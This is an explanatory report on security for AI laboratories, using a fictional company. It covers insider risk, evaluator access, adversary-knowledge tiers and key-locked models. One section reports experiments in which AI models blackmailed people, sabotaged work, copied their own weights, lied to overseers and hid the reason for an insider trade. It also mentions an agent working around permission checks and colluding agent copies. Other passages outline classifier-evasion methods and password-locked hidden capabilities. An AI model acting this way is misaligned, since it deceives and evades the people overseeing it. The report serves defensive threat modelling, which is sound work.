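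Definitions of "insider" differ over which of these engineers they cover. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust and acts in ways that could harm it. This excludes the sleeping engineer, who betrayed nobody. The NPSA, Britain's authority on personnel security, used a similar definition until 2023. It now counts anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Martin and Mercer point out that this makes literally everyone an insider.

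The broad definition is more useful for designing an access system, because the designer has to limit what each account can do before anyone knows whose account will cause harm. The NPSA's wording also covers people who have left Wrenfield and still remember its secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists that risk separately when it applies RAND's grades to unpublished training methods.

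### When the whole company is the adversary

Wrenfield has been the victim so far, but a developer can also be the adversary. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a malicious insider from a malicious developer. The insider works for an honest organisation and has to evade all of its controls, which include code review, data audits, access restrictions and model testing before release. One example in the paper is an engineer who adds poisoned training data so that the model writes code with more security holes.

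A malicious developer is the organisation itself. It controls the training data, the training process and the weights, and it only has to get past outside scrutiny. An example is a company whose AI agent secretly sends users' data back to the company.

Who can defend against an insider attack depends on whether the insider is a single employee or the company's leadership. If one Wrenfield engineer gives a friend unrestricted access to virology answers, the company might catch him through its logs and approval rules. If Wrenfield's leaders decide to sell that access in secret, they control the logs and rules, so customers, auditors, regulators or dissenting employees would have to discover it.

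Outsiders have few ways to check how a model was trained. Zingg and colleagues note that customers of a closed model can only query it and check whether it behaves as expected. Publishing the weights, data and training code would still give outsiders no practical way to confirm that the data produced the model, because training the same model twice doesn't produce the same weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. Developers could train inside secure hardware that records the training process, but researchers have shown this only for small models and for fine-tuning. Users would also have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware, typically the chip manufacturer.

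RAND's scale has no grade for a malicious developer, because it assumes that the developer wants to protect its model. It also mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign and work in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Such a state might force even an honest company to hand over its weights.

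### Contractors and cloud providers

Many people with access to a company's secrets aren't its employees. RAND classes vendors with access to information as a supply-chain risk, separate from human intelligence. But a contractor with a Wrenfield login can do the same things as an employee with the same permissions. The main difference is that Wrenfield didn't hire the contractor and can't see the network the contractor works from.

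Attackers have used this gap. RAND describes how a group based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US government's personnel office. The breach affected tens of millions of background-check records. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview also relied partly on an outside evaluator's expertise.

Cloud providers hold more than a login because a company that rents computers to run its model has to put the weights on them in usable form. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner, Microsoft.

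Renting computers from a cloud provider reduces the risk from burglars and ordinary hackers, but it adds an organisation that physically controls the machines. RAND counts the providers' guarded data centres as a protection at SL1, and most small companies couldn't build anything as secure. Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, would limit the provider's control by protecting the model weights while they are in use. In mid-2024, RAND considered it promising but not ready for commercial use.

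People disagree about whether a cloud provider's executives are "sophisticated insiders". The label matters because a laboratory could promise to withstand corporate spies but exclude sophisticated insiders. If it excluded these executives, the promise would not cover the corporate spies with the easiest route to the weights. Those who favor the label argue that the executives can direct the people who run the machines, which gives them more power over the weights than most of the laboratory's own staff have. Those who oppose it argue that the executives work for another company, which may compete with the laboratory.

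RAND's definitions don't settle how to classify a cloud executive, who could have far more money and staff than an OC3 insider and far more access than an OC3 syndicate. The nearest match in resources is OC4, but RAND wrote that grade with states in mind. A laboratory could make its adversary model clearer by naming its cloud providers and stating what it assumes about them, for example that their executives could order an engineer to copy the weights. Someone can test that assumption whichever label the laboratory prefers.

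### What outside evaluators can reach

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and some need access that no customer gets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines what could go wrong with that access. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI laboratories, evaluation companies and government.

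Their main product is an access–risk matrix. Its eight rows are kinds of access, from asking the model questions to controlling the computers it runs on. Its columns are seven security risks, such as theft and manipulation, plus the use of the model to cause real-world harm. The matrix assigns each row two of three access levels, either black-box and grey-box (AL1 and AL2) or grey-box and white-box (AL2 and AL3).

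A cell gets a "high" rating if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings measure how much the access would help an attacker, not how likely an evaluator is to misuse it or how much damage would follow.

Here are five of the eight rows, with four of the risks:

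| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Manipulation of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading weights and internal states | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | High |
| System prompts and settings | Not rated | Low | Medium | Medium |
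| Computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

Suppose Wrenfield hires a company to test whether retraining can remove the model's refusals. The evaluators have to change the weights, so the third row applies. Wrenfield should worry more about what they might leave behind, and whether their permission to change the weights ends with the contract, than about what they might copy.

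Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, and that write access, the power to change a model's internals, is the riskiest. They also find that stolen logins and permissions nobody has revoked make all the other risks worse. Training data can help an attacker build a similar model, and test results can reveal which safeguards are weak.

Their overall ranking is less convincing. They describe question-and-answer access and evaluation results as the lowest-risk kinds of access, yet each has one "high" rating in the matrix, while access to system prompts and settings has none. They call the ratings indicative and open to change, and the matrix is better used as a checklist than as a score.

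Wrenfield could use the same rows for its own staff, because the ratings depend on what a person can access, not on who employs them. That would help fill the gap in RAND's scale, which covers theft but not tampering. An engineer who can edit the safety controls belongs in the write-access row even if he has never had permission to copy a file.

Giving outsiders access can also lead to a leak when no spy is involved. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta didn't intend it. But someone chose to post the files, so the case also looks like a leak by a recipient Meta trusted.

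### Can an AI agent be an insider?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from Apollo Research, argues for treating them as insiders. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and its memo concerns US government agencies and their contractors, not AI laboratories. The memo reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can do damage, intentionally or not.

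AI models increasingly meet the first condition. Apollo Research reports that models now run on classified US military networks and that one military AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. For the second condition, it cites experiments in which models blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights, or lied to their overseers. Apollo Research accepts that models that do this in artificial tests won't necessarily do it in real use. Its definition also covers mistakes, so Apollo Research doesn't need to show that a model has hostile goals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around permission checks to finish a user's task, which would meet this definition.

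Apollo Research also notes that most US insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software. It recommends testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the harm if testing and monitoring both fail.

Martin and Mercer reach a similar conclusion by replacing "person" with "entity" in their definition of an insider. They expect outsiders to recruit AI systems through hidden instructions or poisoned data, much as a spy agency might recruit an employee. Their evidence of existing AI insiders is thin, as they partly acknowledge. In one of their four examples, a model used a confidential tip to trade shares and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. They argue that this needn't involve deliberate deceit as humans practise it, because the model's goal was to make money and nothing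 connected the management's disapproval to that goal.

On either definition, an agent with internal access can be an insider. But several of the usual protections against disloyal staff work differently on software, so Apollo Research overstates the similarity when it calls the potential risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

One of these is vetting. Wrenfield can check an applicant's references, finances and criminal record, but a new model has no past to check. The company can instead test the model thousands of times, far more than an employee would accept. The results may still mislead. Apollo Research warns that a model's awareness of being evaluated can undermine security assessments. When Wrenfield replaces the model with a new version, it also has to repeat much of the testing.

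AI agents also differ from human insiders in that many can run on the same weights and so share the same flaws. If Wrenfield employs 200 researchers and one is disloyal, the other 199 are probably still trustworthy. But a hidden instruction that fools one of 200 agents running on the same weights may fool them all. Requiring two of these agents to approve every change would add little protection, because the second would tend to make the same mistake as the first.

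Many copies could also act together. Suppose that several hundred of Wrenfield's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, cooperated to break into another company's servers. They would be insiders at Wrenfield, which gave them their tools, and outsiders at the company they attacked. The number of agents wouldn't determine where the attack falls on RAND's scale, which counts experienced professionals. But a defender who pictures an insider as one person with one login would not have planned for an attack like this.

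The threat of punishment also works differently for agents. An employee who steals weights risks prison, dismissal and the loss of a career, whereas no court can imprison a model, and the company that runs it has to answer for the damage. But an agent has no debts for a spy to pay off and, as Martin and Mercer note, doesn't take out grievances on its manager. Wrenfield can also record everything an agent does and withdraw its permissions in seconds. It can treat agents more strictly than its staff, provided that it decides what each agent may access before giving it a login.

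## How can the biometric tiers be applied to AI model access?

RAND grades attackers mainly by their resources, while ISO/IEC 30136 grades them mainly by what they know. Wrenfield, the fictional company, needs to consider both. No standards body or research group appears to have published a version of the biometric tiers for AI model access, so the mapping below is a new, untested proposal.

Some AI researchers already sort attackers in a similar way, and *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) comes closest to the biometric tiers. Its system, LOCKET, adds small sets of extra weights to a language model, one trained on private records and another on the same records with personal details masked. A secret token at the start of a request determines which set the model uses. The paper considers attackers who have no token, have the model's weights or public vocabulary,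 guess tokens, or have obtained a valid token. These cover much of the range from naive to full disclosure. But the paper excludes authorised insiders because their misuse looks the same as legitimate use.

Two other designs assume an adversary who closely matches the standard tier. *SecureGate* (2026) assumes the adversary has the base model's weights, public logs and prompts, but not the organisation's keys. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) publish all of a model's weights and keep only a compact key secret. The key unlocks extra capabilities by rearranging about 5% of the weights.

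AI research uses the labels "black-box" and "white-box" less consistently. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a black-box attacker doesn't know that a defence exists but may still use the classifier's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats an attack that computes gradients as white-box. An AI version of the tiers therefore has to state exactly what the adversary has.

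### The five tiers at an AI company

| Tier | What the adversary has | Typical holder | Test the tier implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | An account and no knowledge of the safeguards | A customer | Testers with no briefing try to get restricted answers from the public product |
| Collision | An account, plus many trial inputs or a similar open model | A persistent outsider | Testers practise on the similar model, then try their best prompts on the real one |
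| Standard | The full design, but no keys | A former employee | Testers read the design documents first, then attack from an ordinary account |
| Advanced | The full design, plus the ability to send chosen inputs to protected components and see the results | A contractor with an internal testing tool | Testers use that tool but can't read the secrets behind it |
| Full disclosure | The full design and the secrets | An administrator, or a spy who has copied the secrets | Testers receive each secret separately, then all of them together |

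The naive tier matches only loosely, because even the naive biometric adversary in Gomez-Barrero's summary has protected records, whereas a customer has nothing of Wrenfield's to analyse. The closest equivalent to a protected record would be an encrypted copy of the weights. A stricter test of this tier would give testers that copy as well as an account, and check that they could do nothing with the copy.

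For the standard tier, Wrenfield has to decide which of its secrets belong to the design. It should count the classifier threshold and the hidden instructions as part of the design, because staff remember them and new versions usually resemble old ones. The secrets that a standard adversary lacks are then the capability key and the weights.

Biometric researchers often start with this tier. *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (2023) describes it as common practice to assume that the adversary knows the protection method. Wrenfield would do better to start with the naive and collision tests, which don't require showing testers its confidential design. If those testers succeed, Wrenfield has found a serious problem. The black-box attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues also showed that attackers don't always need inside knowledge.

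### Wrenfield at each tier

Suppose each adversary wants the detailed virology answers that Wrenfield sells only to vetted laboratories. The table shows whether keeping each secret still makes those answers harder to get. It doesn't show how useful the safeguard itself is, since a classifier, for example, still blocks requests when an attacker knows its threshold.

| Tier | Weights | Capability key | Classifier threshold | Hidden instructions |
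|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Collision | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Standard | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Advanced | Yes | Depends on the tool | No | No |
| Full disclosure of all four | No | No | No | No |

A **naive** adversary might be a customer who asks about a dangerous virus, rewords the question a few times after the classifier blocks the answer, and then gives up. She doesn't know how the classifier works or that a capability key exists. The hidden instructions are the only secret she might easily obtain.

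**Collision.** Another outsider downloads an open-weight model that resembles Wrenfield's but knows less virology. He uses software to write 100,000 disguised versions of his question and finds that 1,000 get past the open model's refusals. He sends only those to Wrenfield, which sees 1,000 suspicious requests instead of 100,000. If 2% of them work there too, he gets 20 answers. (These numbers are invented.) By seeing which requests Wrenfield blocks, he also learns roughly where the threshold is.

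*Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) distinguishes between online searches, in which an attacker submits guesses to a live service, and offline searches on a leaked database. A thief with a gym's leaked face records may be able to confirm a match offline. Wrenfield's outsider has no copy of its model or classifier, so he can look for promising prompts offline but must confirm each one online, where Wrenfield can limit his requests or close his account.

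**Standard.** A former safeguards engineer knows the order of the checks, the subjects the classifier handles badly, the old threshold and most of the hidden instructions. The threshold is of limited use without a copy of the classifier, but knowing those subjects could save him thousands of attempts. He can't remember billions of weights, and he never saw the capability key. If he had seen it, Wrenfield could have replaced it on the day he left.

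**Advanced.** A contractor has a testing tool that shows the classifier's score for any text and whether the classifier would block it. She submits 1,000 texts whose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The threshold is between the highest score that passes and the lowest that doesn't, so she knows it to within about 0.001. More usefully, she can revise a request and watch its score fall without alerting the team that monitors customers.

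Whether the capability key protects the detailed virology answers from her depends on how Wrenfield built the tool. If the tool sends her requests through the server that attaches the key, she can get those answers without seeing the key. Keeping the key secret would still limit the damage, because she couldn't keep using it after Wrenfield closed her login. If the tool shows only classifier scores, the key still protects the virology answers.

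**Full disclosure.** An adversary with all four secrets can run the model on his own computers and train away its refusals, so the secrets no longer protect Wrenfield. A biometric scheme may still have some protection at this tier, because it can destroy information when it creates a record. The closest AI equivalent is a capability the model never learned. A developer could leave dangerous virology out of the training data, and a thief would have to teach it to the model. Wrenfield can't leave it out of its only model, because its vetted customers pay for that capability.

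### Reporting a successful attack rate

The successful attack rate in ISO/IEC 30136 covers only an informed adversary. Reporting a rate for every tier goes beyond the standard, but it would show Wrenfield how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker.

Wrenfield would first have to define an attempt. Suppose it is one tester trying to get a complete answer to one restricted question within eight hours and 500 requests. Ten testers trying the same 20 questions would make 200 attempts per tier. Each tier would have new testers so that nobody carries over what they learned. The results below are invented.

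| Tier | What the testers received | Successes in 200 attempts | Successful attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | An ordinary account | 2 | 1% |
| Collision | An account and a similar open model | 14 | 7% |
| Standard | An account and the design documents | 18 | 9% |
| Advanced | The design documents and a tool that shows classifier scores | 70 | 35% |
| Full disclosure (capability key) | The design documents and the capability key | 200 | 100% |
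| Full disclosure (weights) | The design documents and a copy of the weights | 188 | 94% |

The largest increase that doesn't involve a stolen secret is from 9% to 35%. On these figures, Wrenfield should restrict the testing tool before addressing what former employees remember. The difference between 7% and 9% could easily be chance, so the results don't show that knowing the design helps more than having a similar model.

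A low rate also needs to be read alongside the limits on the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* lists the attacker's knowledge and limits on queries, computing power and time as assumptions that directly affect the result. Wrenfield should therefore publish the limits next to the rate, because it could otherwise make its safeguards look better by giving the testers less time.

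The rates also depend on the testers' skill. If the advanced group had done worse than the standard group, Wrenfield should have suspected that the advanced group's testers were less skilled or hadn't learned to use the tool, because extra access can't make an attack harder.

The two full-disclosure rates are close, but the consequences are very different. Wrenfield can replace a leaked capability key within minutes, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. A report to Wrenfield's managers should include, beside each rate, how hard it would be to recover from a disclosure.

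### Where the mapping fails

"Full disclosure" makes sense for a biometric scheme with one secret key, but AI systems have several secrets, and losing one can be much worse than losing another. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) describes an access system with two secrets, the neural network's weights and a table of numbers used to generate valid keys. It considers one attacker who has the weights but not the table, and another who knows the table. Both could defeat the system, but by different methods, so a claim about whether it survives "disclosure" means little unless it names the secret disclosed.

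Secrets can also leak partially. El Feghali and colleagues consider an attacker who has only part of the key. This attacker knows more than a standard adversary but less than a full-disclosure one, and the ISO scale has no tier between the two.

Even Wrenfield's list of four secrets is incomplete, because it includes the classifier threshold but not the classifier itself. A company acting in good faith could make the same mistake, disclosing every secret on its list to testers but not one it forgot to list.

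Wrenfield could make each of its tiers more precise by listing every secret and whether the adversary has it. *Baiting AI* (2026), which studies attacks on industrial control systems, gives a similar list for its grey-box attacker. The attacker knows which families of detector the operator uses, but not their weights, training data or thresholds. They have data from a related process, and at most one unreliable alert signal per second. On the main test system, they can delay no more than three signals in each control cycle.

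The weights are a deeper problem for the analogy. In face recognition, the face, the secret key and the neural network are separate things, so Song and colleagues could give their BioDeepHash adversary the network's weights and still test whether it could impersonate someone. At Wrenfield, the weights are both the mechanism that answers requests and the most valuable thing to steal. If we assume that a thief already has them, there is no theft left to test. When the adversary's goal is theft, the harshest useful test is one where the adversary has everything except the weights.

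El Feghali and colleagues' design avoids some of this difficulty by protecting a capability inside weights that anyone may download. The key is separate from the published model, much as a biometric key is separate from the recognition network. LOCKET's separation is less complete because its revealing weights contain the private knowledge, so a thief who copied them could load them directly without the token.

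The tiers also include little detail about permissions. *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020) uses the same adversary model for an intruder who steals protected templates and for the operator of the system. This is reasonable if the only question is whether either can reconstruct a face from a template. At an AI company, the difference matters a great deal. Former and current Wrenfield engineers may know exactly the same things, but only the current ones can change the classifier's settings.

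This is also why the tiers don't cover tampering. Suppose a support clerk at Wrenfield can mark any customer as a vetted laboratory. He knows nothing about the classifier or the capability key, so his level of knowledge makes him a naive adversary. He can still give a friend full access to virology answers in a few seconds. The advanced tier doesn't cover him, because an adversary in that tier can choose what a component processes but can't change the component's rules.

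*SoK* (2026), a review of attackers who work together, handles this better by recording what an attacker knows separately from whether they follow the prescribed procedure. Wrenfield could add a similar column to its inventory, showing whether each adversary can only read each component, can also use it, or can change it.

Finally, the tiers do not account for how long an attacker's advantage lasts. The former engineer's knowledge becomes less useful as Wrenfield retrains its classifier. But a forgotten login may work for years, and a backdoor may remain in the model after Wrenfield dismisses the person who planted it.

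### A grid of knowledge and resources

RAND's operational capacity grades describe an adversary's resources, which the biometric tiers omit. The proposed grid below combines the two scales and places four adversaries of Wrenfield on it. The grid uses only the figures for people, time and money from RAND's grades. RAND also counts an insider's access as part of the OC3 grade, so including it would count that advantage twice.

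| Knowledge tier | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Curious customer | | | | |
| Collision | | | Crime syndicate with a similar open model | | |
| Standard | | Former safeguards engineer | | | |
| Advanced | | | | | |
| Full disclosure (weights) | | | | Researcher recruited by a foreign intelligence service | |

The curious customer has a free evening and no special skill. The syndicate has ten professionals but no insider at Wrenfield. The former engineer works alone and funds himself from his savings. The recruited researcher has legitimate access to the weights and a state's resources.

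Adversaries can move around the grid. If the syndicate buys the former engineer's notes, it moves down to the standard tier and stays at OC3. Wrenfield would then face ten professionals who know its design, which is worse than facing either adversary alone. If someone forgot to close the engineer's login to the testing tool, he moves down to the advanced tier without spending anything. If an intelligence service hires him, he moves right, to a higher OC level.

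These moves require different defences. Wrenfield can slow movement down the grid by limiting what each person learns and by closing logins promptly. It has almost no control over movement to the right, because it can't stop a foreign state from spending money, so it can only decide how far to the right its defences should reach.

Wrenfield could use the grid to set a target for each thing it protects. For virology answers, it might aim to stop everyone up to the standard tier and OC3. For the weights, it might aim to stop an OC4 operation that knows every other secret. The second target is more demanding because anyone who stole the weights would also have permanent access to the virology answers.

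A defence that works in one cell should usually work in the cells above it and to its left, because those adversaries have less knowledge or fewer resources. The collision tier is an exception because the standard adversary knows the design but doesn't necessarily have a similar model to practise on. Wrenfield therefore has to test the two separately or give one group of testers both advantages.

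The grid still doesn't show permissions. The support clerk who can approve laboratories would be in the top left cell with the curious customer, although he could do far more harm. Wrenfield would need to write each adversary's permissions next to their name, and could use the list in the access–risk matrix for outside evaluators.

### Do these tests assume attackers who know too much?

A survey by Grosse and colleagues gives reason to doubt the lower half of the grid. From April to July 2023, they asked AI practitioners what people outside a company could access, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six commonly studied kinds of attack.

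One of these is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. White-box evasion requires both access to the model itself and the ability to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders had both. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

Researchers also allowed attackers a generous number of attempts. Most of the black-box evasion methods that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share had no limit.

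*Divided We Fall* (2025) goes further and claims that adversaries can't get white-box access in the real world. If that were true, Wrenfield would waste money by testing for full disclosure, and might reject a good safeguard because it failed against an attack that no real adversary could carry out.

Experiments also show that attacks can be less effective when attackers lack information about the model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) compared attackers who knew everything about a regression model with attackers who lacked its training data and its prior, the assumptions it started from. Weak attacks worked about equally well for both groups, but stronger attacks were much less effective without the missing information. The less informed attackers never succeeded when they tried to distort the model's whole range of predictions rather than its average. Secrecy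 helped in this case, but the result comes from one small regression problem and may not apply to a language model.

The usual reply is that a safeguard that holds against the worst case, an attacker who knows everything, also holds against an attacker who knows less and has no other advantage. Wrenfield then doesn't have to guess what each attacker knows, which it often can't find out.

This reply is sound, but an upper limit can be too high to be useful. In the invented results above, the 100% rate for an attacker with the capability key is a correct upper limit for the curious customer, whose rate was 1%, but Wrenfield can't use it to judge whether ordinary customers are a problem. The full-disclosure test shows what Wrenfield would lose if a secret leaked, and the lower tiers show which attacks to expect while it stays secret. Wrenfield needs both results to decide whether to spend more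 on the classifier or on guarding the key.

The survey's focus on third-party access also limits the objection, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be larger. A company that closes its model to outsiders still has staff or contractors who run it, so the 4.1% figure can't be an estimate of how often anyone has white-box access. The claim in *Divided We Fall* fails for the same reason.

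The respondents' systems also don't closely resemble Wrenfield's. About 53% worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, such as the columns of a spreadsheet, which suggests many of their models were much simpler than a modern language model. But 48.1% took a model someone else had built and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an outsider can practise on a model closely related to the company's, so the collision tier is realistic even when the finished model is private.

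Grosse and colleagues don't recommend relying on outsiders' limited access. They note that companies can easily add a query limit, and they advise against security assessments that depend on settings someone can change. The same advice applies to assumptions about what attackers know. An engineer who resigns from Wrenfield still knows the design, so an assessment that assumed outsiders didn't know it would no longer be correct.

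## What happens to a key-locked model when its secrets leak?

Wrenfield's capability key can't stop a thief who has copied the model's weights, because only Wrenfield's server checks the key. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by building the check into the model, so that its restricted capabilities are available only to someone with a key.

The key can take three forms. It can be a password in the input that the model has learned to recognise. It can be an added component, such as extra weights that the operator attaches only for key holders. Or it can be a list of which of the model's weights to swap.

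A password in the input offers little protection on its own. El Feghali and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few demonstrations were enough to recover the hidden abilities without the password. The weights still contained those abilities, and the password only affected whether the model used them.

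### How four locks work

LOCKET, the system from Shaaban and Elmahallawy, combines a password with added components. Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to get full patient details from a model and everyone else to get masked ones:

1. The hospital trains two adapters, or sets of extra weights, one on the original patient letters and the other on masked copies.
2. It creates a key of 20 random letters and digits, and registers the whole key as a single word in a private copy of the model's vocabulary.
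3. It trains a small router to choose an adapter. The router looks only at the model's internal state at the first position in the prompt, where the key should be.
4. When a request arrives, the router makes its choice, and the system deletes the key and generates the answer. A wrong or missing key leads to the masked adapter.

The model processes text from left to right, so its state at the first position can't depend on anything that comes later. A prompt that tells the model to ignore the lock therefore has no effect on the router.

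El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models, in which the key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges a neuron or an attention head (a component that relates words to one another) with its counterpart in a different layer. The swaps rearrange about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

1. The developer chooses a random key before training starts.
2. The developer trains the model on public text in both arrangements, with and without the swaps. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%.
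3. The developer then trains only the movable weights, in the keyed arrangement, on the private data. A penalty discourages any change in how the public arrangement behaves.
4. The developer publishes the weights. Anyone can run them as they are, and a key holder makes the swaps to get the extra capability.

Yan's SpanKey feeds the key into the middle of the network. Its main secret is a table of numbers with a few rows, often 8 or 16. For each batch of requests, the authorised software multiplies every row by a random number and adds the results to make a fresh key. The network then adjusts its internal signals according to the key. In the version that Yan uses most, the adjustment is

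new signal = old signal × (1 + γ tanh(k)),

where k is the matching number in the key and γ sets the strength. The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, so at γ = 0.5 the key can change a signal by no more than half.

A random key is very unlikely to resemble one from the table. If keys are 1,000 numbers long and the table has 16 rows, on average only 1.6% (16/1,000) of a random key's squared length lies in the directions that the table can produce. During training, the network learns to answer normally when it gets a key from the table and to give an extra answer, "reject", for any other key.

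AdaLoc, described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), removes part of the model and uses the missing part as the key. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%. It saves those weights and their positions in a key file, then sets the weights to zero in the model. An authorised user restores them from the file. When the owner wants to update the model, it trains only the weights in the key. The rest of the model never changes, so customers who have the locked model need only a new key file.

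### With the key and without it

The table shows the gap each design keeps between its two kinds of user, but the results cannot be used to rank the designs because the four studies used different tests.

| Design | Models tested | Example test | With the key | Without a valid key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCKET | Five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | An attacker uses Qwen3-8B to pick a masked name in a court document from 50 candidates | 52.6% | 7.5% |
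| Tiered Language Models | Two language models with 180 and 650 million parameters | The smaller model recalls facts from invented biographies | 100% | 0% |
| SpanKey | Image and language models with up to about 500 million parameters | Qwen2.5-0.5B judges whether a text is positive or negative | 94.5% | 0% |
| AdaLoc | Three image models and three language models | A model sorts images into 100 categories | Matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning | 1.02% |

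For AdaLoc, 1.02% is about what random guessing would achieve. SpanKey's 0% means that the model chose "reject" every time.

LOCKET's 7.5% is well above the 2% that random guessing would give. Some of the difference may come from clues in the surrounding text, but the masked adapter can also leak. Using a smaller model, Shaaban and Elmahallawy generated 15,000 texts with the key and 15,000 without it, and recovered 46 private strings with the key and 3 without.

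They also tested whether an attacker could tell which documents the model had trained on. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, an attacker without the key could pick out the training document about 63% of the time. Masking the names had not hidden the rest of the document. Training the adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, lowered the attacker's success rate to 50%, the same as random guessing. The lock determines which adapter answers, so how much an outsider learns depends on how the developer trained that adapter.

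Yan's early results show how a lock can fail without anyone attacking it. An image classifier he trained only with correct keys scored 90.4% with a correct key, 90.1% with a wrong one and 81.8% with none, because the network had learned to ignore the key, a failure Yan calls key absorption. After he added the "reject" answer and trained on wrong keys too, the classifier scored 90.3% with a correct key and zero otherwise. A developer who tested only authorised requests would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

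SpanKey's gap between correct and wrong keys is less absolute when a model writes text, because the model has no single "reject" answer to give. Yan measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-2, an older language model, had a perplexity of about 15 with a correct key and 38,000 with a wrong one, so its unauthorised output would be useless. This result depended on the strength setting, γ. At γ = 0.01 the key made no difference, and at γ = 2 the model got worse for authorised users.

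The locks also have costs:

- LOCKET adds 0.8% to 1.3% to the number of parameters and less than 4% to the total response time. However, the router accounts for 42% to 50% of the wait before the first word appears.
- Tiered Language Models need a special form of pretraining. It roughly doubles the computation if the developer trains the keyed arrangement at every step, or adds about 5% if it does so at every twentieth step. The smaller model's public version also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.
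- SpanKey needs little extra computation, but it can reduce accuracy. One small image model scored 75.5%, and Yan estimates that it would have reached 80% to 84% without the lock.
- AdaLoc doesn't require retraining to lock a model, but its key is large. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 5% of the weights would take up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that their list of swaps for a model of that size could fit in about 266 kilobytes.

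None of the studies tested a model close in size to those that frontier laboratories sell. El Feghali and colleagues used languages, instruction-following and invented facts as stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, which they couldn't study directly in such small models. They warn that larger models might leak in new ways.

### When the design leaks

LOCKET holds up well against a standard adversary, who knows the design but not the key, as long as its weights stay on the operator's server. Shaaban and Elmahallawy sent it 3,922 prompts, including instructions to ignore the lock, keys with one character missing, and correct keys in the wrong position. The router chose the intended adapter every time. They also tried each of the 128,259 entries in the model's vocabulary as the first word, and only the key made the router choose the revealing adapter.

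Guessing the key isn't practical either. There are 62^20, or about 2^119, possible keys of 20 letters and digits, so an attacker who made a billion guesses would have about a 1 in 2^89 chance of finding it.

These tests support a claim at the standard tier but not the advanced one. Shaaban and Elmahallawy say researchers still need to study attackers who adapt their inputs to the router's behaviour, probe it over several turns, or try to recover the key from the model's behaviour.

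SpanKey's position is weaker because Yan assumes that the attacker doesn't know the strength setting or which layers receive the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, both would be public and security would rely only on keeping the table secret. Yan's main experiments used random wrong keys or no key, so they test the model against a naive adversary. He notes that someone with unlimited queries might be able to estimate which keys the table can produce, so he assumes that the operator limits requests.

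### When the weights leak but the key does not

The main reason to build a lock into a model is to resist a thief who can retrain it privately, with no server to limit the number of attempts.

SpanKey fails this test. Without a key, Yan's locked digit classifier rejected 99.2% of the images, so a thief would get almost nothing from it. But after brief retraining on 50 labelled images, about five for each digit, its accuracy rose to 97.9%. The same network reached only 64.8% when trained only on those 50 images. The attack didn't need the table, the strength setting or the layers.

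Recognising handwritten digits is easy, and a larger model with harder tasks might need more data. But the locked classifier had kept nearly everything it had learned about digits, and the lock mainly changed how it used that information at the end. Yan makes no cryptographic claims for SpanKey and says it can't withstand a leak of the weights combined with a small amount of labelled data.

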